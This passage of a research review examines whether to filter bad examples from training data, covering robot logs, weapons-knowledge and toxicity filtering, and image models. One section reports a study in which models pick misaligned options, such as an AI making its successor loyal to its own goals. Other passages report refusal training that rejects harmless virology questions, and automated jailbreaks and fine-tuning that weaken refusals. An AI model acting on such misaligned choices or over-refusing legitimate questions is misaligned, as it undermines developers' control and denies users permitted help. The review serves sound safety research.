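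Tian and colleagues argue that it is very hard to estimate how often a reward model scores bad behaviour as good using only examples of good behaviour. Some engineers would prefer to measure the model's uncertainty, to avoid collecting examples of dangerous behaviour, but that uncertainty can be low for a video of a spill because the rest of the video resembles the training data.

### How many bad examples are enough?

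Few teams face a choice between all their failures and none. Burnwal and colleagues varied the number. Their method, OSIL, starts with a large log of high-reward runs whose safety nobody has labelled, and a small set of runs that people have marked as bad. It trains a cost model so that a bad run should have a higher total cost, C, than a run from the large log:

probability that the bad run costs more = exp(C_bad) / [exp(C_bad) + exp(C_log)]

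Training pushes this probability towards 1. The policy is then trained to imitate the large log, with a penalty for actions that the cost model predicts will lead to trouble.

On six simulated tasks, OSIL had a much lower cost than plain cloning and came close to a method that had access to the true rewards and costs. On one task, the researchers cut the marked set from 50 runs to 20, 10 and then 5. Safety gradually worsened as the set shrank, though OSIL did better than the rival methods at every size. They think the smaller sets covered fewer of the ways a run can go wrong.

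There was no sudden collapse, and even five bad examples still helped. But the large log kept its unlabelled dangerous runs throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of having fewer labelled failures. Xue and colleagues ran a harsher test by deleting every failure.

### Imitate the good runs, train the critic on all of them

Because the case for filtering concerns imitation and the case against it mostly concerns critics, an obvious compromise is to train the policy to imitate only good behaviour and train the critic on all the data.

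IQL makes this easy because its policy imitates recorded actions with different weights. An action's weight is exp(βA), where the advantage A is the critic's estimate of the action's value minus the average value expected from that state, and β sets how strongly the advantage affects the weight. In the example with the lucky risky actions, suppose β is 1 and the policy trains on the 990 successes and the 1,000 safe actions. If the critic trained on all the data, its estimate for the risky action is −9.01. Each safe action then gets about 13,500 times the weight of a risky one, and the policy almost never takes the risk. If the engineers also deleted the ten disasters from the critic's data, the estimate rises to 1, and the policy takes the risky action 62% of the time.

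Wang and colleagues tested this design on their navigating robots, with nine successful records for every one from a run that ended in a collision:

| Training | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, successes only | 82.22% | 13.11% |
| IQL, successes only | 83.27% | 12.33% |
| IQL, successes and collisions mixed | 80.80% | 14.80% |
| IQL, critic on everything, policy on successes | 85.33% | 10.89% |

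The methods ranked in the order the theory predicts, with mixing everything together worst and the split design best on both measures. But each trial had 150 runs, so the split design's advantage over success-only IQL was about two collisions per trial, and the results of individual trials overlapped. In real-world tests on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, only the split design avoided all collisions, though the tests covered only a few courses.

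The split and mixed designs also seem to differ in how often they use collision records. These records made up 10% of the dataset, and the mixed version appears to have used them at that rate. In the split design, they made up only 1.5% of each batch for the critic, because the researchers worried that more would make the robot too cautious. Part of the improvement may come from this lower share rather than from the split.

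PROCO also keeps its synthetic violations out of the policy's training, so it provides a second test. When Xue and colleagues also used all the simulated steps to train the policy and the reward critic, the average cost hardly changed (0.58 instead of 0.60), but the reward fell from 0.14 to 0.05. Keeping the simulated data separate therefore made the robot more useful but no safer. The researchers suspect that errors in the simulation had distorted the reward estimates.

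It is also not obvious which runs are good. Wang and colleagues sort whole runs by how they end, and a run can last 40 seconds, so a collision at the end may disqualify half a minute of good driving. Discarding runs in which the robot nearly hits a wall and then recovers is more dangerous, because these runs show how to get out of trouble, which Wang and colleagues say expert demonstrations rarely do. Without them, the critic may still detect the danger, but the policy has no recovery to copy. The compromise is sound in principle and the early results favour it, but only if the good runs include near misses that ended well.

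### What caution can't estimate

Risk-averse methods plan for bad outcomes instead of average ones, so they might seem to make this unnecessary. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) lists several older versions, including maximising the worst possible return and penalising returns that vary a lot. Other methods minimise conditional value at risk (CVaR).

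All of these measures can estimate the risks that appear in the log, such as variation in delivery times, but not the harm from events that someone has removed. Once the delivery robot's ten collisions are removed, every run has the same collision penalty, so minimising any of these measures doesn't teach the robot to avoid collisions. After filtering, the absence of collisions shows only that the filter worked, whereas in an unfiltered log it would be some evidence that collisions are rare.

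Another cautious approach is to assume the worst about actions unlike those in the log. This can keep a robot close to familiar behaviour, but unfamiliar actions aren't necessarily dangerous, and infeasible states may be common in the log. CCAC and CPQ both use deliberately pessimistic cost estimates, yet they had the two highest average costs in the experiments by Xue and colleagues. One task, HalfCheetah, accounts for much of both figures, but without it the averages would still be about 7 and 13, far above the limit of 1. Pessimism worked much better once PROCO supplied a description of what counts as a violation.

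### Catastrophes that drop out of memory

Failures can also disappear from an agent's training data without anyone choosing to delete them. Agents that learn by trial and error usually store recent experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. As the agent improves, it has fewer accidents, and new records gradually replace those of earlier accidents.

In work that first appeared in 2016, Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple game. A player walks left or right on a hill, earns more reward higher up, and dies by stepping off the edge at the top. A DQN agent quickly learned to stop short of the edge, but with further training it lost this behaviour and walked off again. The researchers compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians periodically to keep avoiding them.

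Keeping every record doesn't fully solve this. Suppose an agent crashes 100 times in its first million steps and then drives safely for another million. A buffer of the latest million steps contains no crashes, while a buffer of all two million contains 100. With batches of 32 records from the larger buffer, a crash is sampled about once in 625 updates, and less often as safe driving accumulates.

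Their remedy is a separate "fear model" with its own permanent store of danger states, the states shortly before each catastrophe. Half of its training examples always come from this store. It estimates the probability F that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, and the agent's learning target becomes

reward + value of the best next action − λF

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. On the hill, agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Simply sampling the catastrophes more often did not improve on the ordinary agent.

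The number of steps the fear model looked ahead mattered for the same reason that infeasible states do. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, a fear model that looked only five steps ahead often failed, because five steps before a failure the pole was already bound to fall. Looking 20 steps ahead worked much better. Results on Atari games were mixed. The fear model reduced deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it raised the score and left the death rate about the same.

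Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found the same forgetting in Pong, where they declared the bottom of the screen off limits. A person first blocked every attempt to go there. After that, the agent could enter the zone but paid a penalty larger than anything it could earn in an episode. It learned to stay away most of the time, yet its rate of violations settled at a low level above zero, because it had to repeat the mistake to relearn the penalty. (In Space Invaders, reward clipping prevented them from setting such a large penalty at all.)

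A separate classifier worked better. It was trained on 4.5 hours of the person's decisions and stayed in place permanently to block dangerous actions. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent still found situations that the classifier misclassified.

In more recent work on fixed logs, Wang and colleagues reserve 1.5% of each batch for collisions. This serves much the same purpose as the permanent danger store, though the share is far smaller than one half. Failures in a fixed log aren't displaced by newer data, but a company that retrained its robots every month on the latest year of data would face the problem again, because each new log would contain fewer accidents as the robots improved.

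## Removing dangerous knowledge from language-model data

FourCastNet couldn't forecast a Category 5 storm when its training data contained no strong cyclones. That is a failure in a weather model, but some developers of language models want a similar gap in their models' knowledge of dangerous subjects. A model trained without any text about biological weapons may be unable to help anyone make one, however the person asks.

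Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and in tests by Maini and colleagues, a little further training on harmless data weakened the refusals. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, because the developer can't recall the copies or monitor their use.

### From definition to test

Two teams published filtering experiments in August 2025. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, removed text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both teams followed the same steps.

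Nobody can list every dangerous document on the web, so both teams began by defining what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 biology documents collected for WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge whose questions are harmless in themselves. The Anthropic team wrote rules describing what counts as harmful.

To score the documents, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from the biology collection, then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to need a closer look. A small classifier could then judge the rest, and the whole procedure used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

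Anthropic compared six ways of scoring documents for dangerous knowledge, using test documents written by a language model. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, worked best, with an F1 of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining collection. A much smaller model trained for the task reached 0.94. When the team combined the two to filter real data, a model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained with no filter. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents, so a good score on those documents is weak evidence that a filter works.

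A lower filtering threshold catches more hazardous text but also deletes more ordinary science. In Anthropic's tests, an overly aggressive filter harmed harmless chemistry and biology first. O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% there. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the *Deep Ignorance* filter's recall at 98% and its precision at 44%, so it catches nearly all the hazardous text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

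Both teams then trained models from scratch on the filtered data, and others on unfiltered data for comparison. To keep the amount of training data equal, O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the filtered text, and Anthropic drew on a larger pool. A shortage of data therefore can't explain any difference between the models, though it might explain the results from the robot logs without violations.

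Testing has to cover both hazardous knowledge and ordinary skills, and the hazard test is easy to design badly. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version of the test that scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

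### What the filtered models lost

The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion parameters. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, lowered the score further. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

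Anthropic's effect was smaller. Accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and since guessing gives 25%, the relative reduction is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove. Scores for general knowledge, science, prose and code didn't fall significantly, though the mathematics results were noisy. Chen and colleagues call the model medium-sized but don't publish its parameter count or the share of data removed, so the result is hard to compare with *Deep Ignorance*.

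Both experiments measure recall of facts, but building a weapon takes much more than knowing facts about it. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots.

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models answered well. Filtering had removed stored knowledge but not the ability to understand a supplied text. The researchers point out that this adds little danger where the information is easy to find, since a person could look it up directly. A company could also use this ability by connecting a filtered model to a library that only trusted researchers can access.

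The effects of filtering last longer than those of post-training safeguards. Further training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Deliberately restoring the knowledge took more than ten times as much training in filtered models as in models with post-training safeguards, but that is still not much computing. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

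They also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering. It often raised the filtered models' hazard scores, perhaps because even false biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

### Deleting words instead of documents

If an article about growing salad indoors contains half a sentence about food poisoning, a filter that works on whole documents must keep or remove the entire article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead remove only the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge. They tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to show dangerous abilities.

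A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. Token filtering changes the quantity that training reduces to

loss = the sum, over all tokens, of m × (−log of the probability the model gave to that token)

where m is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical words as context but gets no training in predicting them. A stricter version also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never reads them at all.

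For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged biology knowledge less than document filtering did. The largest model trained with the stricter version of token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology and no worse on other subjects.

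The filtered models still produced text about medicine, but one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Anyone who removes a subject from the training data therefore also has to decide how the model should respond to questions about it.

Token filtering needs accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A lower filtering threshold can compensate in larger models, but it also reduces their ability in everything else somewhat.

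Shilov and colleagues accept that some labels will be wrong and try to control where the network stores hazardous knowledge. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as hazardous can change only that part, and text labelled as safe trains the rest with the reserved part switched off. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network normally. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

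This can work even when some of the unwanted text is unlabelled, because that text still mostly changes the reserved part. To measure this, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and tried to remove the Spanish. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as ordinary training on 965,000 tokens would have taught it, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

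The researchers then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained with either of two document filters, one of which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method required about 5–6% more computing. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text.

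### Does it still work in bigger models?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, because the unfiltered models improved faster on the removed subject than the filtered ones did. This trend might not continue, since a bigger model might learn a forbidden subject from the few documents that a filter misses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say it is unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

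Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins and trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The table shows how much the largest model improved on the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations, measured by rank correlation with laboratory results:

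| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Viral proteins removed | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filtered models got almost all the benefit of larger size on ordinary proteins, but only about a third of it on viral ones. Training on other virus families did little to make up for a missing family. The weather model, however, learned a good deal about hurricanes in one ocean from storms in another. How much knowledge a filter removes depends on whether similar cases remain in the data, so a team can't work it out from how much data the filter deletes.

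Anyone with the removed data could reverse the loss with little further training, although larger models needed more. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try to make the loss harder to reverse by actively suppressing the unwanted subject during pretraining as well as filtering it out. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

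### Can a model refuse what it doesn't understand?

The robots' safety critics needed examples of violations to recognise danger. If language models also need such examples, a model trained on filtered data might answer a dangerous request because it can't recognise the danger.

Rathi and Radford tested this, again with medicine as the stand-in. They first checked whether the filtered models' internal activity still separated medical words from others. It did, almost as well as in the unfiltered model, and the gap was smaller in larger models. Then they trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. On new questions, the model trained with the stricter token filter refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

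So a model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford think it learns to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is much easier than judging danger. But this boundary is crude. The filtered models struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed. A model with a similar gap in virology could probably learn to refuse every question about dangerous viruses, but it might not be able to tell a nurse's question from a weapon-maker's.

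Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue for keeping the hazardous text for this reason. They mark hazardous sentences with a special token that only the company's own software can insert. The model learns to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse them when it is absent, which is how the public uses it. They compared this with refusal training alone and with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The figures are for a 14-billion-parameter model writing its own answers:

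| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless virology questions refused | Harmless virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 0.4% | 0% | 24.7% |
| Marking | 87.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |

The unlearned model hardly ever refused and mostly gave wrong answers, some of which still contained usable detail. Marking gave the best balance, though the model still refused nearly a third of the harmless questions. Lee and colleagues also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs.

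This is consistent with Rathi and Radford. A model seems to need little knowledge of a subject to refuse it entirely, but a lot to separate dangerous requests from safe ones within it. However, Lee and colleagues didn't include a filtered model in their comparison, and their method protects only models that a company keeps on its own servers. An open-weight model would still contain the dangerous knowledge.

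None of these teams tested whether a filtered model can help a defender, for example by screening suspicious laboratory orders or planning a response to an outbreak. Scores on school and college biology don't measure this well, because defensive work often draws on the knowledge that the filter removes. A developer could keep two models and limit the complete one to vetted users. The method of Shilov and colleagues produces both from a single training run, because zeroing the reserved part of the complete model gives the filtered one.

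### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when it targets a broad domain of knowledge than a narrower behaviour. Casper and colleagues similarly read the evidence as showing that filtering whole fields of science or engineering can give lasting protection, while filtering for simple tendencies or niche scientific topics does not. The two judgements aren't independent, because Casper helped to write both and co-led *Deep Ignorance*, the main evidence for filtering broad domains.

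O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because technical knowledge is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so deleting those documents leaves the model with nothing to reconstruct it from. A tendency such as writing abuse or going along with a harmful request requires no rare facts; for example, a model can put together an insult from words it has read in harmless sentences.

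That explanation is plausible for behaviour but doesn't account for niche scientific topics, which also involve precise knowledge. Perhaps a language model can fill a small gap using what it learned from neighbouring subjects, while protein models seem less able to. In a protein model with 650 million parameters, removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses, 0.11% of the data, harmed the prediction of viral sequences well over half as much as removing 4.8% did.

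When filtering fails, it is also hard to tell whether the target was unsuitable or the filter was poor. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and they complain that developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing the filtering used. Bengio and colleagues add that filters make mistakes, that web text comes in many languages, and that whether a passage is harmful depends on its context. Computer security may be the hardest case, since an attacker and the engineer who repairs the software need to understand the same flaw. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a model's usefulness to attackers without also limiting its usefulness to defenders.

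## Removing toxic text and accounts of misbehaviour from language-model data

Developers filtered abuse out of training text years before anyone tried to remove virology from it, and for a different purpose. They want a model that doesn't write abuse, and filtering tends to help with that. But it also tends to make the model worse at recognising abuse that users post, which many developers need it to do.

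### Early tests of toxicity filters

In the largest early test, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They scored documents with Perspective, a Google tool trained on online comments that people had marked as obscene, insulting or threatening. A score near 1 means a document is very likely to be toxic, and the filter removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

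The heavily filtered models wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying it, even though the researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text before the identification tests. The filters also lowered scores on most kinds of questions that had nothing to do with toxicity:

| Documents removed from C4, a web collection | Share of data kept | Change in average question-answering score |
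|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7 |

The researchers note that training on less text may explain some of the decline. It probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because removing the 8% of documents that seemed least toxic raised the average score.

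They also tried a quality filter, which keeps text that resembles Wikipedia and books. Models trained on the filtered text were better at answering questions and identifying toxic text, but they also wrote more toxic text. One reason may be that the toxic documents in these collections were better written, on average, than the others. Books were the most toxic source and among the best written. That can't be the full explanation, because a filter that removed the best-written documents also made the models more toxic.

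Longpre and colleagues advised developers to protect a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and to curb its toxic output afterwards.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard tested similar advice in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on clean web text and added text from 4chan, a forum with few restrictions on what people post. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs at each level. Every model trained on the same amount of clean text, roughly 20 billion tokens, so a shortage of it can't explain the differences between them.

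The idea behind the experiment concerns how a network stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. A network has more concepts to store than it has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. The researchers define a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

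Here v is an arrow of length 1 in the concept's direction. Entanglement is 0 if the arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If an engineer pushes a model's activity 10 units away from toxicity and the entanglement is 0.8, the push also moves some other concept by 8 units, and the model may get worse at something unrelated. If the entanglement were 0.4, the other concept would move by only 4 units.

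The researchers first trained a toy network that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions, which forces at least one pattern to have an entanglement of at least √[(12 − 4)/(11 × 4)] ≈ 0.43. Patterns scarce in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of them, their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' average of about 0.8.

They then looked for the same effect in the real language models by training simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of single attention heads, which are small components of the network. On average, these classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. But the 4chan model had more heads that gave high accuracy, which are the ones that matter for steering.

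Steering changes the activity of the 30 selected heads while the model generates text, to make its output less toxic. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Language loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for every figure.

| Model and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Language loss |
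|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The strongly steered 4chan model scores far better than the strongly steered clean model, but it is less fluent. Its higher loss means that its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, is about 40% higher. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. With weak steering, the losses are almost equal and the 4chan model is less toxic on both tests, by a wide margin on ToxiGen. The 4chan model with medium steering has about the same loss as the strongly steered clean model, and it is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic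 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Asking the models to avoid toxic content also worked better on the 4chan model. With that instruction, both models had a loss of 2.62, and the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests.

The researchers also tested further training, because most companies use it instead of steering to shape their models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers.

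| Share of 4chan text | ToxiGen after fine-tuning | ToxiGen after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts after DPO | Language loss after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 2.75 |

The 5% row is especially good evidence because toxicity fell on both tests with no loss of fluency. Fine-tuning alone made little difference at any level.

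In the steered models, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, toxicity was lowest at 10% on one test and 15% on the other. The researchers don't recommend 10% as a general rule and say developers would have to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

They also attacked the models with automatically generated text designed to make them comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 92 of 200 requests for the clean model and 77 of 200 for the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

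The benefit also depends on someone applying steering or further training afterwards. Without either, the 4chan model was considerably more toxic than the clean one, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the steering.

### Stories about badly behaved AI

Web text, from science fiction to safety research, also contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive their makers. If a language model learns from these accounts how an "AI assistant" behaves, it might behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

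One version trained on unfiltered text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative accounts of other intelligent non-human beings. This removed about 9% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating some of the rest. The other two versions trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set, AI systems misbehaved in high-stakes situations, and in the other they acted well. The documents included news stories, research papers and film plots.

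The test gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one of them, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own goals. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources, but not about the 1,503 drawn from textbooks, so the second group tests whether the effect carries over to new situations. The figures are the share of misaligned choices before any post-training:

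| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus accounts of misbehaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus accounts of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents, the AI considers the harmful option before rejecting it. The filtered model was trained on hardly any examples of AI systems in such situations, good or bad.

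The accounts of misbehaviour did less harm than the title's reference to self-fulfilling misalignment might suggest. A model that picks the misaligned option 51% of the time has no overall preference for misbehaving, since guessing between two options would give 50%. The extra accounts made no difference on the textbook scenarios.

All four versions then went through the same post-training. The version with extra accounts of misbehaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered version. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with 4chan, early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But when they added accounts of misbehaviour only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misaligned choices lasted through post-training. The version with accounts of good conduct remained the best. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, 9%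 of its choices were misaligned, compared with 34% for the unfiltered version.

Adding good accounts reduced average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, including the surprising result for misbehaviour. The drop from 45% to 9% is too large to dismiss as chance, and it also appeared on the scenarios without matching documents.

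### Unsafe images and the case for filtering

The best controlled evidence that filtering reduces harm comes from image generation. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model on collections of about 8 million images with different shares of unsafe ones, such as violence, nudity and self-harm. Each model then produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts intended to elicit something unsafe:

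| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts | Unsafe output, safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

The whole effect came from adversarial prompts, so ordinary users would notice no difference. Removing the unsafe images did not measurably reduce image quality.

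The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 1 million and one of 7.9 million. The model trained on the smaller collection produced unsafe output 26.2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the model trained on the larger one. Training for twice as long, which doubled the model's exposure to the unsafe images, hardly changed the rate.

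Even when Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four classifiers all judged safe, the model produced unsafe output 13.6% of the time. They conclude that the model can compose unsafe pictures from safe parts. As the unsafe share of the training data rose, the model produced much more nudity and sexual content, but hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend, perhaps because they depend more on context than on what a particular object looks like.

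Some of the benefit of filtering disappeared after further training on attractive, entirely safe photographs. Unsafe output from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model was still the safest, but its lead over the model whose training data contained 9.6% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

These results don't contradict the 4chan experiment, where the model also became more toxic with more toxic data before safety training. Any conflict would be in the results after safety training, which the image researchers didn't try. They also measured only the harm a model produces. An image generator may be satisfactory even if it can't recognise violence, but a chatbot has to recognise a threat before it can respond properly.

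### Replacing harmful text

Maini and colleagues favour filtering, although deletion alone made their models comply with more harmful requests. The improvement came from the text that replaced the deleted documents. The researchers scored documents from 0 (safe) to 5. They had a language model rewrite those scoring 1 to 3 with an explanation of the risks or history, and turned those scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also turned these refusals into educational articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

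| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The researchers measured these rates after post-training and further training on harmless data. Finally, they inserted a warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining and had the software avoid continuations likely to contain the marker. This lowered the rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only in post-training.

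The model trained only on the safest text averaged 42.7% on nine standard tests, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on ordinary web text. This makes it less likely that the first model behaved worse because it was less capable, and more plausible that it lacked practice with unsafe material, as the researchers suggest. However, such tests can miss gaps in particular subjects.

It is harder to tell how much the filtering contributed to the final result, because the published steps all start from filtered text and none adds the refusals and moral education to ordinary web text. In the closest comparison, by Tice and colleagues, filtering added little once the good examples were included. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) extends the work of Maini and colleagues by starting the interventions at different points in pretraining. Models that received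 them earlier showed no obvious loss of ability and even seemed somewhat more capable.

### What quality classifiers and blocklists throw away

The filters in these experiments target toxicity or a particular subject. Many pretraining pipelines also remove text, including some rare, valuable documents, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

A quality classifier learns to distinguish a small set of polished documents from ordinary web pages, so its score measures resemblance to the polished set. Developers score the whole collection and keep the top-scoring fraction. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that this filtering improves results on standard tests but doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting text from the polished set, because the classifier would reject part of that set too. A well-informed document can get a low score if it looks like an ordinary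 web page.

Another common type of classifier looks for educational value. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes how developers have a large language model score sample documents from 0 to 5 and then train a small model to reproduce the scores. As the title suggests, style may influence the result. A worker's badly spelled account of a chemical leak could contain details that no textbook has, and still score lower than a smooth encyclopaedia entry about chemical safety. (That example is hypothetical; neither of these works measures the loss of accident reports.)

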